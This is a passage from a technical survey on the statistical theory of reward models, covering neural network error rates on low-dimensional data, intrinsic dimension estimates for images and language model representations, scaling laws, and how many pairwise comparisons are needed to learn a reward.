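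Kohler and colleagues also allow surfaces with edges and corners, such as the surface of a cube, whose reach is zero. They require only that distances on each patch stay within constant factors of distances between the corresponding coordinates. However, their result requires the target to be smooth throughout the D-dimensional space, and the bound contains $(\log n)^6$. The best network size depends on the unknown d and s, but choosing the size on held-out data gives the same rate.

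Reward models are usually transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) extends the theory to transformers that learn smooth functions on low-dimensional surfaces. Its error bound depends exponentially only on the intrinsic dimension d. The transformers it constructs have on the order of log d layers, whatever the target error ε, whereas Chen and colleagues' networks need more layers as ε shrinks or D grows. Havrilla and Liao say that how d affects the amount of computation needed to reach a given error is still an open question.

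### Data near a surface

Photographs of the mug contain sensor noise, so they lie near the two-dimensional surface but not exactly on it, and the theorems above no longer apply. The noise spreads the photographs through a layer around the surface that contains small D-dimensional balls, so the layer's Minkowski dimension is D, however thin it is.

Jiao, Shen and colleagues prove a bound for data within a small distance ρ of a surface. The exponent has the same form, but with d replaced by a number of order d log D. For the photographs, d log D is about 18. If the hidden constants are set to 1, halving the squared error at s = 2 takes about 49 times as many examples, compared with 2.8 times when the data lie exactly on the surface. The distance ρ must also shrink as the network grows. They do not know whether the exponent's dependence on D can be removed.

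They had more success with the constants. For data exactly on a smooth surface, they recover the exponent that depends on d, with a constant that grows only linearly with D. But the constant also contains the factor $(6/\tau)^{2d}$. With a reach τ of 0.5, this factor is about 21,000 for d = 2 and $4 \times 10^{21}$ for d = 10, so a curved surface can make the guarantee useless even when D contributes little to the constant. They describe the constants in earlier work, including Chen and colleagues', as exponential in D, whereas Chen and colleagues mention only log D and the geometric quantities listed above. The two accounts are compatible if those quantities grow with D.

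For sets of low Minkowski dimension, Jiao, Shen and colleagues avoid the $5^D$ by first projecting the data linearly onto a space whose dimension is a fixed multiple of d. The projection can be chosen to approximately preserve all distances between data points, and the first layers of a network can compute it exactly. The remaining layers then work in the smaller space. The constant becomes proportional to D, though it is still exponential in the projected dimension. The projected dimension also replaces d in the exponent of the rate, so the rate is slower than Nakada and Imaizumi's.

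Nagler and Langer (2026) treat noisy data differently in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*. Their approximation theorem needs a bound on the number of cells only at the resolution the network uses, not in the limit as the cells shrink to zero. As in the cell argument, deviations from a d-dimensional set therefore do no harm while they are small compared with the cell width, and a third of the width is small enough.

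A grid with K divisions per coordinate has $K^D$ cells, but only about $K^d$ of them contain data, and the network in Nagler and Langer's proof needs the polynomial's coefficients only for those. The occupied cells have no simple numbering because the surface could be anywhere. They therefore map the cells' corner points to a line so that no two coincide, and encode the coefficients in the digits of numbers that the network stores and decodes. This construction works for fully connected networks with many combinations of width and depth, and it reduces the logarithmic factor in the squared-error bound to $(\log n)^{2s/(2s+d)}$. For s = 1 and d = 10, the bound decreases as n grows from n = 3 onwards.

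Nagler and Langer also show why the network needs to be slightly larger than if the surface were known. A class of functions designed for one known surface can achieve an error of ε with complexity (the logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions) of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. A class that works for every d-dimensional set needs only an extra factor of log(1/ε). They let the constants depend on D without tracking how, and note that constants in such results typically grow exponentially with dimension. For data near a surface, then, one theorem has a moderate constant but a poor exponent, while the other has a good exponent but an unknown constant.

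### When the target is simple too

Unlike nearest-neighbour regression, a network can learn the brightness judge's scores at the one-dimensional rate, since its weights can give the angle no influence on the output. Nagler and Langer's second theorem covers this case. It concerns functions built in stages, where each component is smooth and takes inputs that are few in number or lie on a low-dimensional set. The slowest component determines the rate. If $d^*$ and $s^*$ belong to the component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness, then

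$$\text{squared error} \approx n^{-2s^*/(2s^*+d^*)} (\log n)^{2s^*/(2s^*+d^*)}.$$

The brightness judge's score has two stages. The first computes average brightness, which is a linear function of the pixels, so it has derivatives of every order and its ratio can be made as small as necessary. The second maps that one number to how much the judge likes it. If this function has two derivatives, its ratio is 1/2, and the squared error falls as $n^{-4/5}$ instead of $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms, which is the rate for the preference dimension, k = 1. The gain is larger when the surface has more dimensions. For d = 10, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data at the one-dimensional rate and about 11 times as much at the ten-dimensional rate.

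Errors in one stage also carry over to later stages. If each component magnifies an error by at most a factor of C > 1, the final error is at most $\ell\, C^{\ell-1}$ times the largest error in any of the ℓ stages. For ten stages and C = 2, this factor is 5,120. It doesn't depend on n, so the rate is unchanged, but a reward that depends on a long chain of judgements, each sensitive to small changes in its inputs, could require far more examples than the rate alone suggests.

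The table compares the results. Rates are for the squared error, without constants.

| Result | Where the data lie | Dimension in the exponent | Rate in n | Remaining cost in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | on a smooth surface | d | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)} (\log n)^3$ | log D and geometric constants; D log D extra weights |
| Nakada and Imaizumi | on a set that may be jagged | Minkowski dimension | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, up to logarithms | constant of order $5^D$ |
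| Kohler and colleagues | on a surface that may have edges | d | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)} (\log n)^6$ | constant not specified |
| Jiao, Shen and colleagues, exact surface | on a smooth surface | d | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)} (\log n)^8$ | constant proportional to D |
| Jiao, Shen and colleagues, noisy surface | within a small distance of a surface | $d'$, of order d log D | $n^{-2s/(2s+d')} (\log n)^8$ | log D in the exponent |
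| Havrilla and Liao | on a low-dimensional surface | d | error bound exponential only in d | not exponential |
| Nagler and Langer | on or near a low-dimensional set | d, or $d^*$ for functions built in stages | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)} (\log n)^{2s/(2s+d)}$ | constant not tracked |

### Finding the network

Most of these theorems concern the network that fits the training data best in a chosen class. Developers train networks with some form of gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it may stop at a worse fit. The survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues separates the possible sources of error:

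$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \text{approximation error} + 2 \times \text{statistical error} + \text{optimisation error}.$$

The approximation error is the error of the best network in the class. The statistical error is the largest gap, for any network in the class, between the average loss on the training data and on new data. The optimisation error is how much worse the trained network fits the training data than the best network would. Classical analyses assume the optimisation error is zero.

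The networks in the theorems also differ from those in use. With a million examples, s = 2 and d = 10, the best size is about 19,000 weights, leaving aside constants, logarithms and the terms in D. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. Jiao, Wu and colleagues describe a second group of results that limit the size of the weights instead of their number, and so allow networks of any width. These results still assume a perfect fit. A third group also covers training, for an architecture made of many small networks running in parallel. The weights are trained by projected gradient descent, which moves them back into an allowed region after each step. The resulting bound includes all three errors, but extending such results to other architectures is still an open problem.

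The optimisation error can be significant. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with only three nodes can fit a given dataset is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for all datasets unless P = NP. Real datasets may be much easier than the worst ones. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani and colleagues (2024) study how hard learning is when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

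An example based on learning parity with noise, a standard hard problem, shows why low dimension and gentle curvature are not enough to make learning fast. Suppose each input is a string of D bits, and the correct label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. A random 10% of the labels are wrong. There are $2^D$ possible subsets, so a number of examples proportional to D contains enough information to identify the right one, and a ReLU network with about D units can represent the answer. Yet all known algorithms take time that grows almost exponentially with D, and cryptographers rely on this difficulty.

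The bit strings are the corners of a D-dimensional cube. A smooth curve can visit every corner, changing one bit at a time, without bending sharply or coming close to itself, so its reach doesn't shrink as D grows. The label can change smoothly between 0 and 1 along the curve. If the data sit at the corners, the learner faces exactly the same problem as before, even though the data lie on a one-dimensional surface with a reasonable reach and the target is smooth.

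The rate theorems don't contradict this, because their constants include the surface's area, which here is the length of the curve. For D = 100, the curve is about $10^{30}$ units long. With any feasible number of examples, the training set will almost certainly not include the corners next to a new input on the curve.

Limiting the area removes this obstacle. If a surface has area A, about $A/h^d$ well-spread examples are enough to place one within a distance of order h of every point. If that many examples are available, averaging the labels of nearby ones predicts any target with limited slope accurately, with little computation. An efficient learning method therefore exists, although this does not prove that gradient descent on a neural network will do as well. Higuchi and colleagues' result about hidden directions is a reason for caution even when the area is small, because their training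 procedure takes longer to find the direction as the ambient dimension grows.

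## Is real data low-dimensional, and is text?

The rates in the last two sections are useful only if the inputs have few dimensions. According to the manifold hypothesis, images, text and similar data lie on or near a surface whose dimension d is far smaller than the number of coordinates D. Measurements on images support this fairly well, although the measured dimensions are high enough to leave a lot unexplained. For text, the answer depends on which representation one measures and at what scale.

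### The hypothesis and its weaker forms

Stated this loosely, the hypothesis can never fail. A long and crooked enough curve can pass through any finite set of points, so every dataset would count as one-dimensional. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, made the claim testable by setting limits on the surface's dimension, volume and reach (which controls how sharply it can bend). Given an error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ, their test determines whether some surface within those limits fits the data to within ε. The number of samples it needs depends on all five quantities. The conditions for the two answers overlap slightly, so in borderline cases either is correct.

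Nobody can run this test as published because the paper describing it leaves out the values of key constants, as Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who assume that a surface exists and estimate its dimension.

Real data may satisfy only a weaker version of the hypothesis. They may lie near a surface instead of on it, as photographs with sensor noise do, and they may lie on several separate surfaces. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) let each surface have its own dimension, so the standard hypothesis is the special case in which all the dimensions are equal. They found that in common image datasets, pictures of different classes of object tend to lie on disconnected surfaces, with estimated dimensions that vary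 from class to class. The dimension can also change within one connected set, as it does where a sheet narrows to a thread.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a union of surfaces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional surface. That surface also determines the rate at which error falls once n is large enough. If it contains only 1% of the training data, it may add little to the average error at realistic sample sizes. But if optimisation against a reward model makes responses from that surface common, the reward model's errors there will add more to the average.

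### Estimating a dimension from distances

Estimators of dimension estimate $d$ from how the number of data points within a small radius $r$ grows, since that number is proportional to $r^d$. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents TwoNN, a method that uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

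Suppose the density of the data is constant within the distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio μ exceeds some number t exactly when the nearest neighbour lies in the inner ball of radius $r_2/t$, which takes up a fraction $t^{-d}$ of the volume. Hence

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log\big(1-F(t)\big) = d\,\log t,$$

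where F(t) is the share of ratios that are at most t. The density has cancelled out. If we plot the left side of the second equation against log t, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope d.

Here is the calculation for five photographs of the mug from earlier sections, using invented distances to their neighbours in a larger collection. The rows are sorted by μ.

| Photograph | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | μ | log μ | F | −log(1 − F) |
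|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| E | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.90 | 1.36 | 1.0 | infinite |

The fit excludes photograph E because its last entry is infinite. The best-fitting line through the origin and the other four points has a slope of 1.9, close to the true dimension of 2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut that uses only the median ratio, which is 1.45 here. Half of all ratios exceed the median, so d = log 2 / log 1.45, which is also 1.9.

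Five points are far too few in practice. With 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01. They routinely leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, since a few extreme ones can change the line's slope. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6 to 22.

The other common estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004, uses more neighbours. If $T_j$ is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, and m is the number of neighbours, the estimate at that point is

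$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_m}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Similarly, if the density is constant out to the m-th neighbour, the logarithm of $T_m/T_j$ averages $1/d$ over the closer neighbours, so the inverse of that average estimates $d$. Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier, but it also enlarges the region in which the density has to be constant and the surface nearly flat.

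### Noise, scale and small samples

Facco and colleagues tested the effect of noise by taking 50,000 points on a flat plane and perturbing them slightly in 20 other directions. On random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the plane's dimension, 2. On larger subsets the estimate rose, because the nearest neighbours were so close that noise accounted for much of the distance between them. More data can therefore make the estimate worse if the aim is to count only the directions in which the data vary substantially. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, instead compare more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth. Their estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise and shows how the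 dimension changes with scale.

Small samples usually push the estimate down when the true dimension is high. Ten thousand points in a 100-dimensional cube have a typical spacing of about $10{,}000^{-1/100}$, or 0.91 of the cube's side, so even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. The ratios μ also become harder to tell apart as the dimension rises, with a median of 1.41 in 2 dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100.

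Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, measured this error on artificial photographs. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. When they set all but a few of these numbers to zero, the images' dimension could not exceed the number left free. They then applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to 10,000 images of basenjis, a breed of dog:

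| Free numbers | Estimate with m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

With up to about 32 free inputs, the estimates are roughly right for some choice of m, but the estimator could not distinguish 64 free inputs from 128. The true dimension may be lower than the number of free inputs, because the network may ignore some of them. But Schulte and Rügamer also found that both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator give estimates that are too low on surfaces of known high dimension, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension. Many researchers therefore treat such estimates as lower bounds.

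### Images

Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of real image datasets at 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on m. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates. The datasets ranked in almost the same order for every m, but the order was less consistent across estimators. TwoNN, for example, gave 15 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), although handwritten digits should vary in fewer ways than photographs.

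Pope and colleagues also tested whether dimension affects learning. They generated images of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, all 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and trained the same kind of network to tell the breeds apart. The networks needed more examples to reach a given test error when there were more free numbers. Varying the resolution from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the free numbers fixed at 128, made almost no difference. This fits the theorems, where the exponent depends on d, not D.

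The second half of the experiment is an easy test to pass, since enlarging an image mostly duplicates pixels. In the first half, letting more numbers vary makes the dogs more varied, which may also complicate the boundary between the breeds, so the dimension was not the only thing that changed. Pope and colleagues got similar results when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 256 to 2,560 directions. Adding noise in more directions raised the estimated dimension and usually the number of examples needed. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions also generally needed more examples, with some exceptions when samples were small. The gap between CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers was smaller than expected from their dimensions.

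These estimates explain only part of how networks learn from images. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, but the worst-case formula applied to it earlier, with the same error and smoothness, requires $10^{15}$ if the dimension is 26 and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ if it is 43. Image labels must therefore be easier to learn than the hardest functions on a surface of this dimension, perhaps because they depend on fewer features or are smoother.

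### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer then computes a new list, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. Unlike an embedding, a hidden state depends on the context. The linear head of a reward model turns the model's final hidden state into a score.

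Schulte and Rügamer point out that there are only countably many finite sequences of tokens, so any set of hidden states that a language model computes from them has dimension zero under the usual definitions. This result is of limited use because the definitions describe the limit as the cells shrink to nothing, when every text has a cell to itself. At the resolutions that a realistic training set can support, many texts share a cell, and the number of occupied cells can still grow quickly as the cells shrink. For text, it is more useful to measure how this number grows over those resolutions.

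For each token's embedding, Robinson and colleagues counted how many others lie within a radius r, and plotted the logarithm of this count against log r. On a smooth surface, the slope equals the dimension and stays constant for radii below the reach. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly (at the 0.001 level). They also tested a weaker hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows but not to rise. A rope fits this weaker hypothesis because it is three-dimensional up close but looks like a curve from further away.

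| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but this is not evidence that the surface is smooth at the others. The local dimensions also vary widely. In GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius dimension below 20 and another quarter above 531, which is impossible on a single surface of constant dimension. The weaker hypothesis was also rejected at a few tokens in three of the four models, including some words with several uses, such as "affect" and "monitor".

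The result depends on the assumed reach, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a smooth but sharply curved surface could produce the same changes in slope. The network theorems would still be of little help in that case, because their constants grow quickly as the reach shrinks. Theorems that only count occupied cells can apply to irregular sets.

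Robinson and colleagues prove that context cannot smooth out these irregularities for every context length, and that under certain conditions the irregularities persist in the output of almost every transformer. Mistral and Pythia meet those conditions if we use the small-radius dimensions. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these persistent irregularities are one reason small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer so much, but they did not measure whether prompts with irregular tokens give less stable answers.

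The hidden states of language models appear to have a much lower intrinsic dimension than their number of coordinates. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension for six models peak at 19 to 22, while the hidden states have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for models whose hidden states have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Estimates typically rise over the first layers and fall in later ones.

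When Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Gride estimates of intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers of all three. They argue that the dimension itself cannot have risen, because nearly every layer of a neural network can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and a map of this kind never increases the dimension of a set.

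They attribute the rise to near and far neighbours moving away by similar amounts in early layers, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1. For example, distances of 1.0 and 1.2 have a ratio of 1.2, and a median ratio of 1.2 corresponds to a dimension of 3.8. Adding 2 to each distance lowers the ratio to 1.07 and raises the estimate to 10.7. Across layers, the estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this evenness a better description of what the estimates capture.

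The estimates can still be useful. A layer that magnifies faint variation a thousandfold leaves the dimension unchanged in the limit of tiny distances, but it may make that variation large enough to matter at the scale of the training data. An estimate can therefore be correct at one scale and of little use at others. Comparisons between studies need caution because, as *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns, estimates for text are sensitive to the embedding model, and different estimators are not directly comparable.

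### Does a lower dimension go with better generalisation?

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, showed the same photographs to different image-recognition networks. They estimated the dimension of each network's internal representations with the Levina–Bickel estimator and compared it with the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Networks whose representations had lower dimension were more accurate. The correlation weakened as the neighbourhoods used for the estimate grew. It persisted, though less strongly, across 51 networks of four architectures.

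Larger networks had lower dimensions (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the number of weights) and higher accuracy, and so did networks trained on more data. Size and data could therefore explain the correlation between dimension and accuracy, even if dimension itself has no effect. Testing this would require changing the dimension while keeping size and data fixed. Yu and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear, and they studied only vision models.

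The evidence for language models is thinner. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports that more accurate Llama models tend to have lower dimensions in the last layer, but calls the dimension only a "weak proxy" for generalisation. Larger models gave higher estimates of dimension in Havrilla and Liao's *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, the source of the transformer theorem in the previous section. Their estimate for one collection of text rose from 15.6 with a model of 410 million weights to 20.0 with one of about 12 billion.

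All these studies measure a trained network's representations of its inputs. Their low dimension may result from the network having learned the task well, whereas the theorems treat low dimension as a property of the data that makes learning easier. Pope and colleagues' experiments are closer to the theory because they changed the data.

### Can dimension explain scaling laws?

As developers train larger networks on more data, the test loss often falls as a power of the number of weights W or of the number of examples n. These regularities are called scaling laws. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent for W from the intrinsic dimension. Suppose a network uses its weights to divide the data surface into about W regions of width h. Since there are about $h^{-d}$ such regions, $h = W^{-1/d}$. A ReLU network is piecewise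 linear, and a linear piece misses a smooth target by an amount of order $h^2$, so the squared error is of order $h^4$:

$$\text{loss} \propto W^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}.$$

The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise, once we subtract the part due to the text's own unpredictability.

The derivation assumes that the target has no special structure, such as being a sum of simpler parts, so Sharma and Kaplan expect α to be at least 4/d. They also define the data surface using only the features that matter for the prediction. For a reward model, that would bring d closer to the preference dimension k.

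Their first test trained small "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input features. The students' measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. For GPT-type language models, the agreement was much worse. The observed exponent is 0.076, which corresponds to a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. A dimension of 90 predicts an exponent of 0.044, so the loss falls faster than predicted. The inequality allows this, but it would also allow any faster fall. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the measured dimension may be too high because a transformer can superimpose several data surfaces in the same layer.

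Havrilla and Liao tested the exponent for n, assuming a smoothness of s = 1, for which their theorem gives $2/(2+d)$. They trained models with 125 million weights on three datasets: web pages, database code and simple children's stories. The amount of data varied by a factor of about 1,000. To estimate d, they applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours to final-layer hidden states, in batches of 4,096. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually too high. The children's stories had the lowest estimated dimension and the highest exponent, as the theory predicts.

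An error of 0.02 in the exponent can change the estimate of how much data is needed by a factor of about three. Halving the loss takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data if the exponent is 0.10, but about 320 times as much if it is 0.12.

The exponent for W fits less well. With s = 1, the prediction is 2/d. For GPT-2, Havrilla and Liao estimate that d is 15.6 for web text, with hidden states of 768 coordinates. This gives a prediction of 0.13, well above the observed 0.076. They describe their predictions as too low, but the causes they propose, such as insufficient training of the largest models, would lower the observed exponent and so make the predictions too high.

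They have one test that avoids estimating $d$. If the two exponents are $2/d$ and $2/(2+d)$, either one determines the other. The table includes this test for GPT-2 and for Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind.

| Test | Basis of the prediction | Predicted exponent | Observed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type models, number of weights (Sharma and Kaplan) | 4/d with d = 90 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
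| GPT-2, number of weights (Havrilla and Liao) | 2/d with d = 15.6 | 0.13 | 0.076 |
| Three text datasets, number of examples (Havrilla and Liao) | 2/(2 + d) | within 0.02 of observed | 0.10–0.15 |
| GPT-2, number of examples (Havrilla and Liao) | exponent for W | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, number of examples (Havrilla and Liao) | exponent for W | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The same observed exponent, 0.076, is above the prediction in the first row and below it in the second. One reason is that the two pairs of researchers' estimates of the dimension of text differ by a factor of almost six. They used different estimators and models, and nobody has an independent measurement to show which estimate is closer. Using 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 19 for artificial images generated with 16 numbers free to vary, so an estimate of 15.6 for text could be about right if hidden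 states behaved like those images.

The other reason is smoothness. Sharma and Kaplan's derivation amounts to s = 2, while Havrilla and Liao assume s = 1. Since only the ratio of s to d matters, a wrong dimension can give the right exponent if the assumed smoothness is wrong by the same factor. With d = 15.6 and s = 2, the predicted exponent for n would be 0.20 instead of 0.11, and the close agreement on text would disappear.

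Exponents also depend on the fitting method. Havrilla and Liao fit a straight line to the logarithm of the test loss, but that loss can never reach zero, because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the unavoidable part of the loss is 2 and the rest falls from 1 as $n^{-0.3}$. Over a thousandfold increase in data, the total falls from 3 to 2.13, and a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot gives an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. Such differences in fitting may explain much of the gap between the exponents for GPT-2 and Chinchilla, which are 0.076 and 0.34 for the number of weights. With s = 1, these would imply dimensions of 26 and 6, although both models learned from large collections of general text.

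## How many comparisons does it take to learn a reward?

The regression theorems assume noisy scores, whereas a comparison has only two possible outcomes. Much of the theory carries over if the comparisons meet extra conditions, but the guarantees get weaker. Two theorems for neural networks trained on comparisons give slower rates than the regression theorems, and one of the two cannot be correct as stated.

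### What one comparison reveals

Suppose two responses to a prompt differ in reward by $u$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the first with probability $\sigma(u)$. Fisher information measures how much one such choice reveals about $u$. It is the reciprocal of the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate from one observation can have, and here it equals

$$I(u) = \sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

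The information $I(u)$ is largest when the responses are equally good, where it equals 1/4. One comparison then gives as much information as a direct measurement of the difference with a noise variance of 4. Information from independent judges adds, so n judgements give a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(u)}$. The middle row below is for the pair of answers about the South African president.

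| Reward difference u | Chance that a judge picks the first response | Information per judgement | Judgements for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.18 | 560 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

Easy comparisons show which response is better but give very little information about how much better it is. When two responses differ in reward by 5, almost every judge picks the better one, and only the rare exceptions help to tell whether the difference is 5 or 6.

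Scores are not always more informative than comparisons, though. Scoring two responses separately, each with noise variance v, gives an estimate of their difference in reward with variance 2v. When the responses are equally good, the two scores give more information about this difference than one comparison does only if v is below 2.

### From choices to rewards

Theorems about comparisons usually start by bounding the excess loss, which is how far the learned reward's expected loss lies above the true reward's. A small excess loss means that the model predicts judges' choices almost as well as possible. How closely it must then match the true rewards depends on the curvature of the loss, which is again $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. If all true and learned differences lie between −B and B, the curvature is at least $\gamma = \sigma(B)(1-\sigma(B))$, and

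$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2} \times \text{mean squared error of the reward differences}.$$

With an excess loss of 0.001, the root mean squared error of the reward differences is at most 0.10 if B is 1, 0.55 if B is 5, and 6.6 if B is 10. The loss hardly changes between a 99.9% and a 99.99% chance of winning, so a model can predict choices almost perfectly and still get large differences badly wrong.

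To bound the error of the scores themselves, we also need to fix the constant that comparisons don't determine. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, adopt the convention that the rewards of all available responses to a prompt sum to zero.

In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) add a third option to every comparison. The judge may choose either response or a fixed reference with a reward of zero. Because the reference is always the same, it puts the rewards for different prompts on one scale, which ordinary pairs cannot do. Their theorem therefore applies to richer data than most developers collect. They also confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1. In a plain pair, this would mean that no response could beat another more than 73% of the time, so their judges are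 quite noisy.

Finally, the comparisons have to link the responses to one another. Suppose a prompt has m possible responses, $e_i$ is the error in the score of response i, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that pit response i against response j. If the errors sum to zero, then

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)^2 \;\ge\; \lambda_2 \sum_i e_i^2.$$

The left side is the mean squared error on the pairs that judges compared. The number $\lambda_2$ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the shares. For ten responses, $\lambda_2$ is 0.22 if judges compare all pairs equally often, and 0.11 if they only compare one response with each of the others. If they compare each response only with the next one along a line, it is 0.011. The bound on the scores is then 20 times weaker than for all pairs,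 because errors can build up over the line's nine links. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, $\lambda_2$ is zero, and the data don't determine the difference between the groups.

Luo and colleagues assume that $\lambda_2$ stays above some positive constant. This suits a short menu of responses that is the same for every prompt, such as a list of products to recommend, but not free text. The eigenvalues of the matrix add up to 2, so $\lambda_2$ can be at most $2/(m-1)$, which is close to zero when $m$, the number of possible responses, includes every possible text. A preference dataset may also contain only one pair of responses for each prompt. What the reward model learns from one pair can then help with another only if the two pairs have something in common, such as features.

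### When the reward is a weighted sum of features

The simplest model of shared features is linear. Each prompt and response has a list of p known features, $\varphi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)$. A reward model with a frozen representation and a trainable linear head fits this description. A comparison then depends only on the difference in features, $z = \varphi(x,y_1)-\varphi(x,y_2)$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximum likelihood gives weights $\hat\theta$ with

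$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta)\cdot z_i\big)^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{p}{\gamma^2 n},$$

leaving out a constant, a small regularisation term and a term for the confidence level. Here γ is again the smallest curvature of the loss over the allowed range.

The proof starts from the slope of the training loss at the true weights. This slope would be zero if judges' choices matched their probabilities exactly. Random choices make it nonzero, but its squared size, in units suited to the data, averages at most $p/(4n)$. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so its minimum is no further from the true weights than the size of the slope divided by γ. Squaring this distance and averaging gives a mean squared error of at most $p/(4\gamma^2 n)$. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and γ close to 1/4, the bound on the root mean squared error is about 0.4. An error of that size would turn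 an even choice into a 60–40 one.

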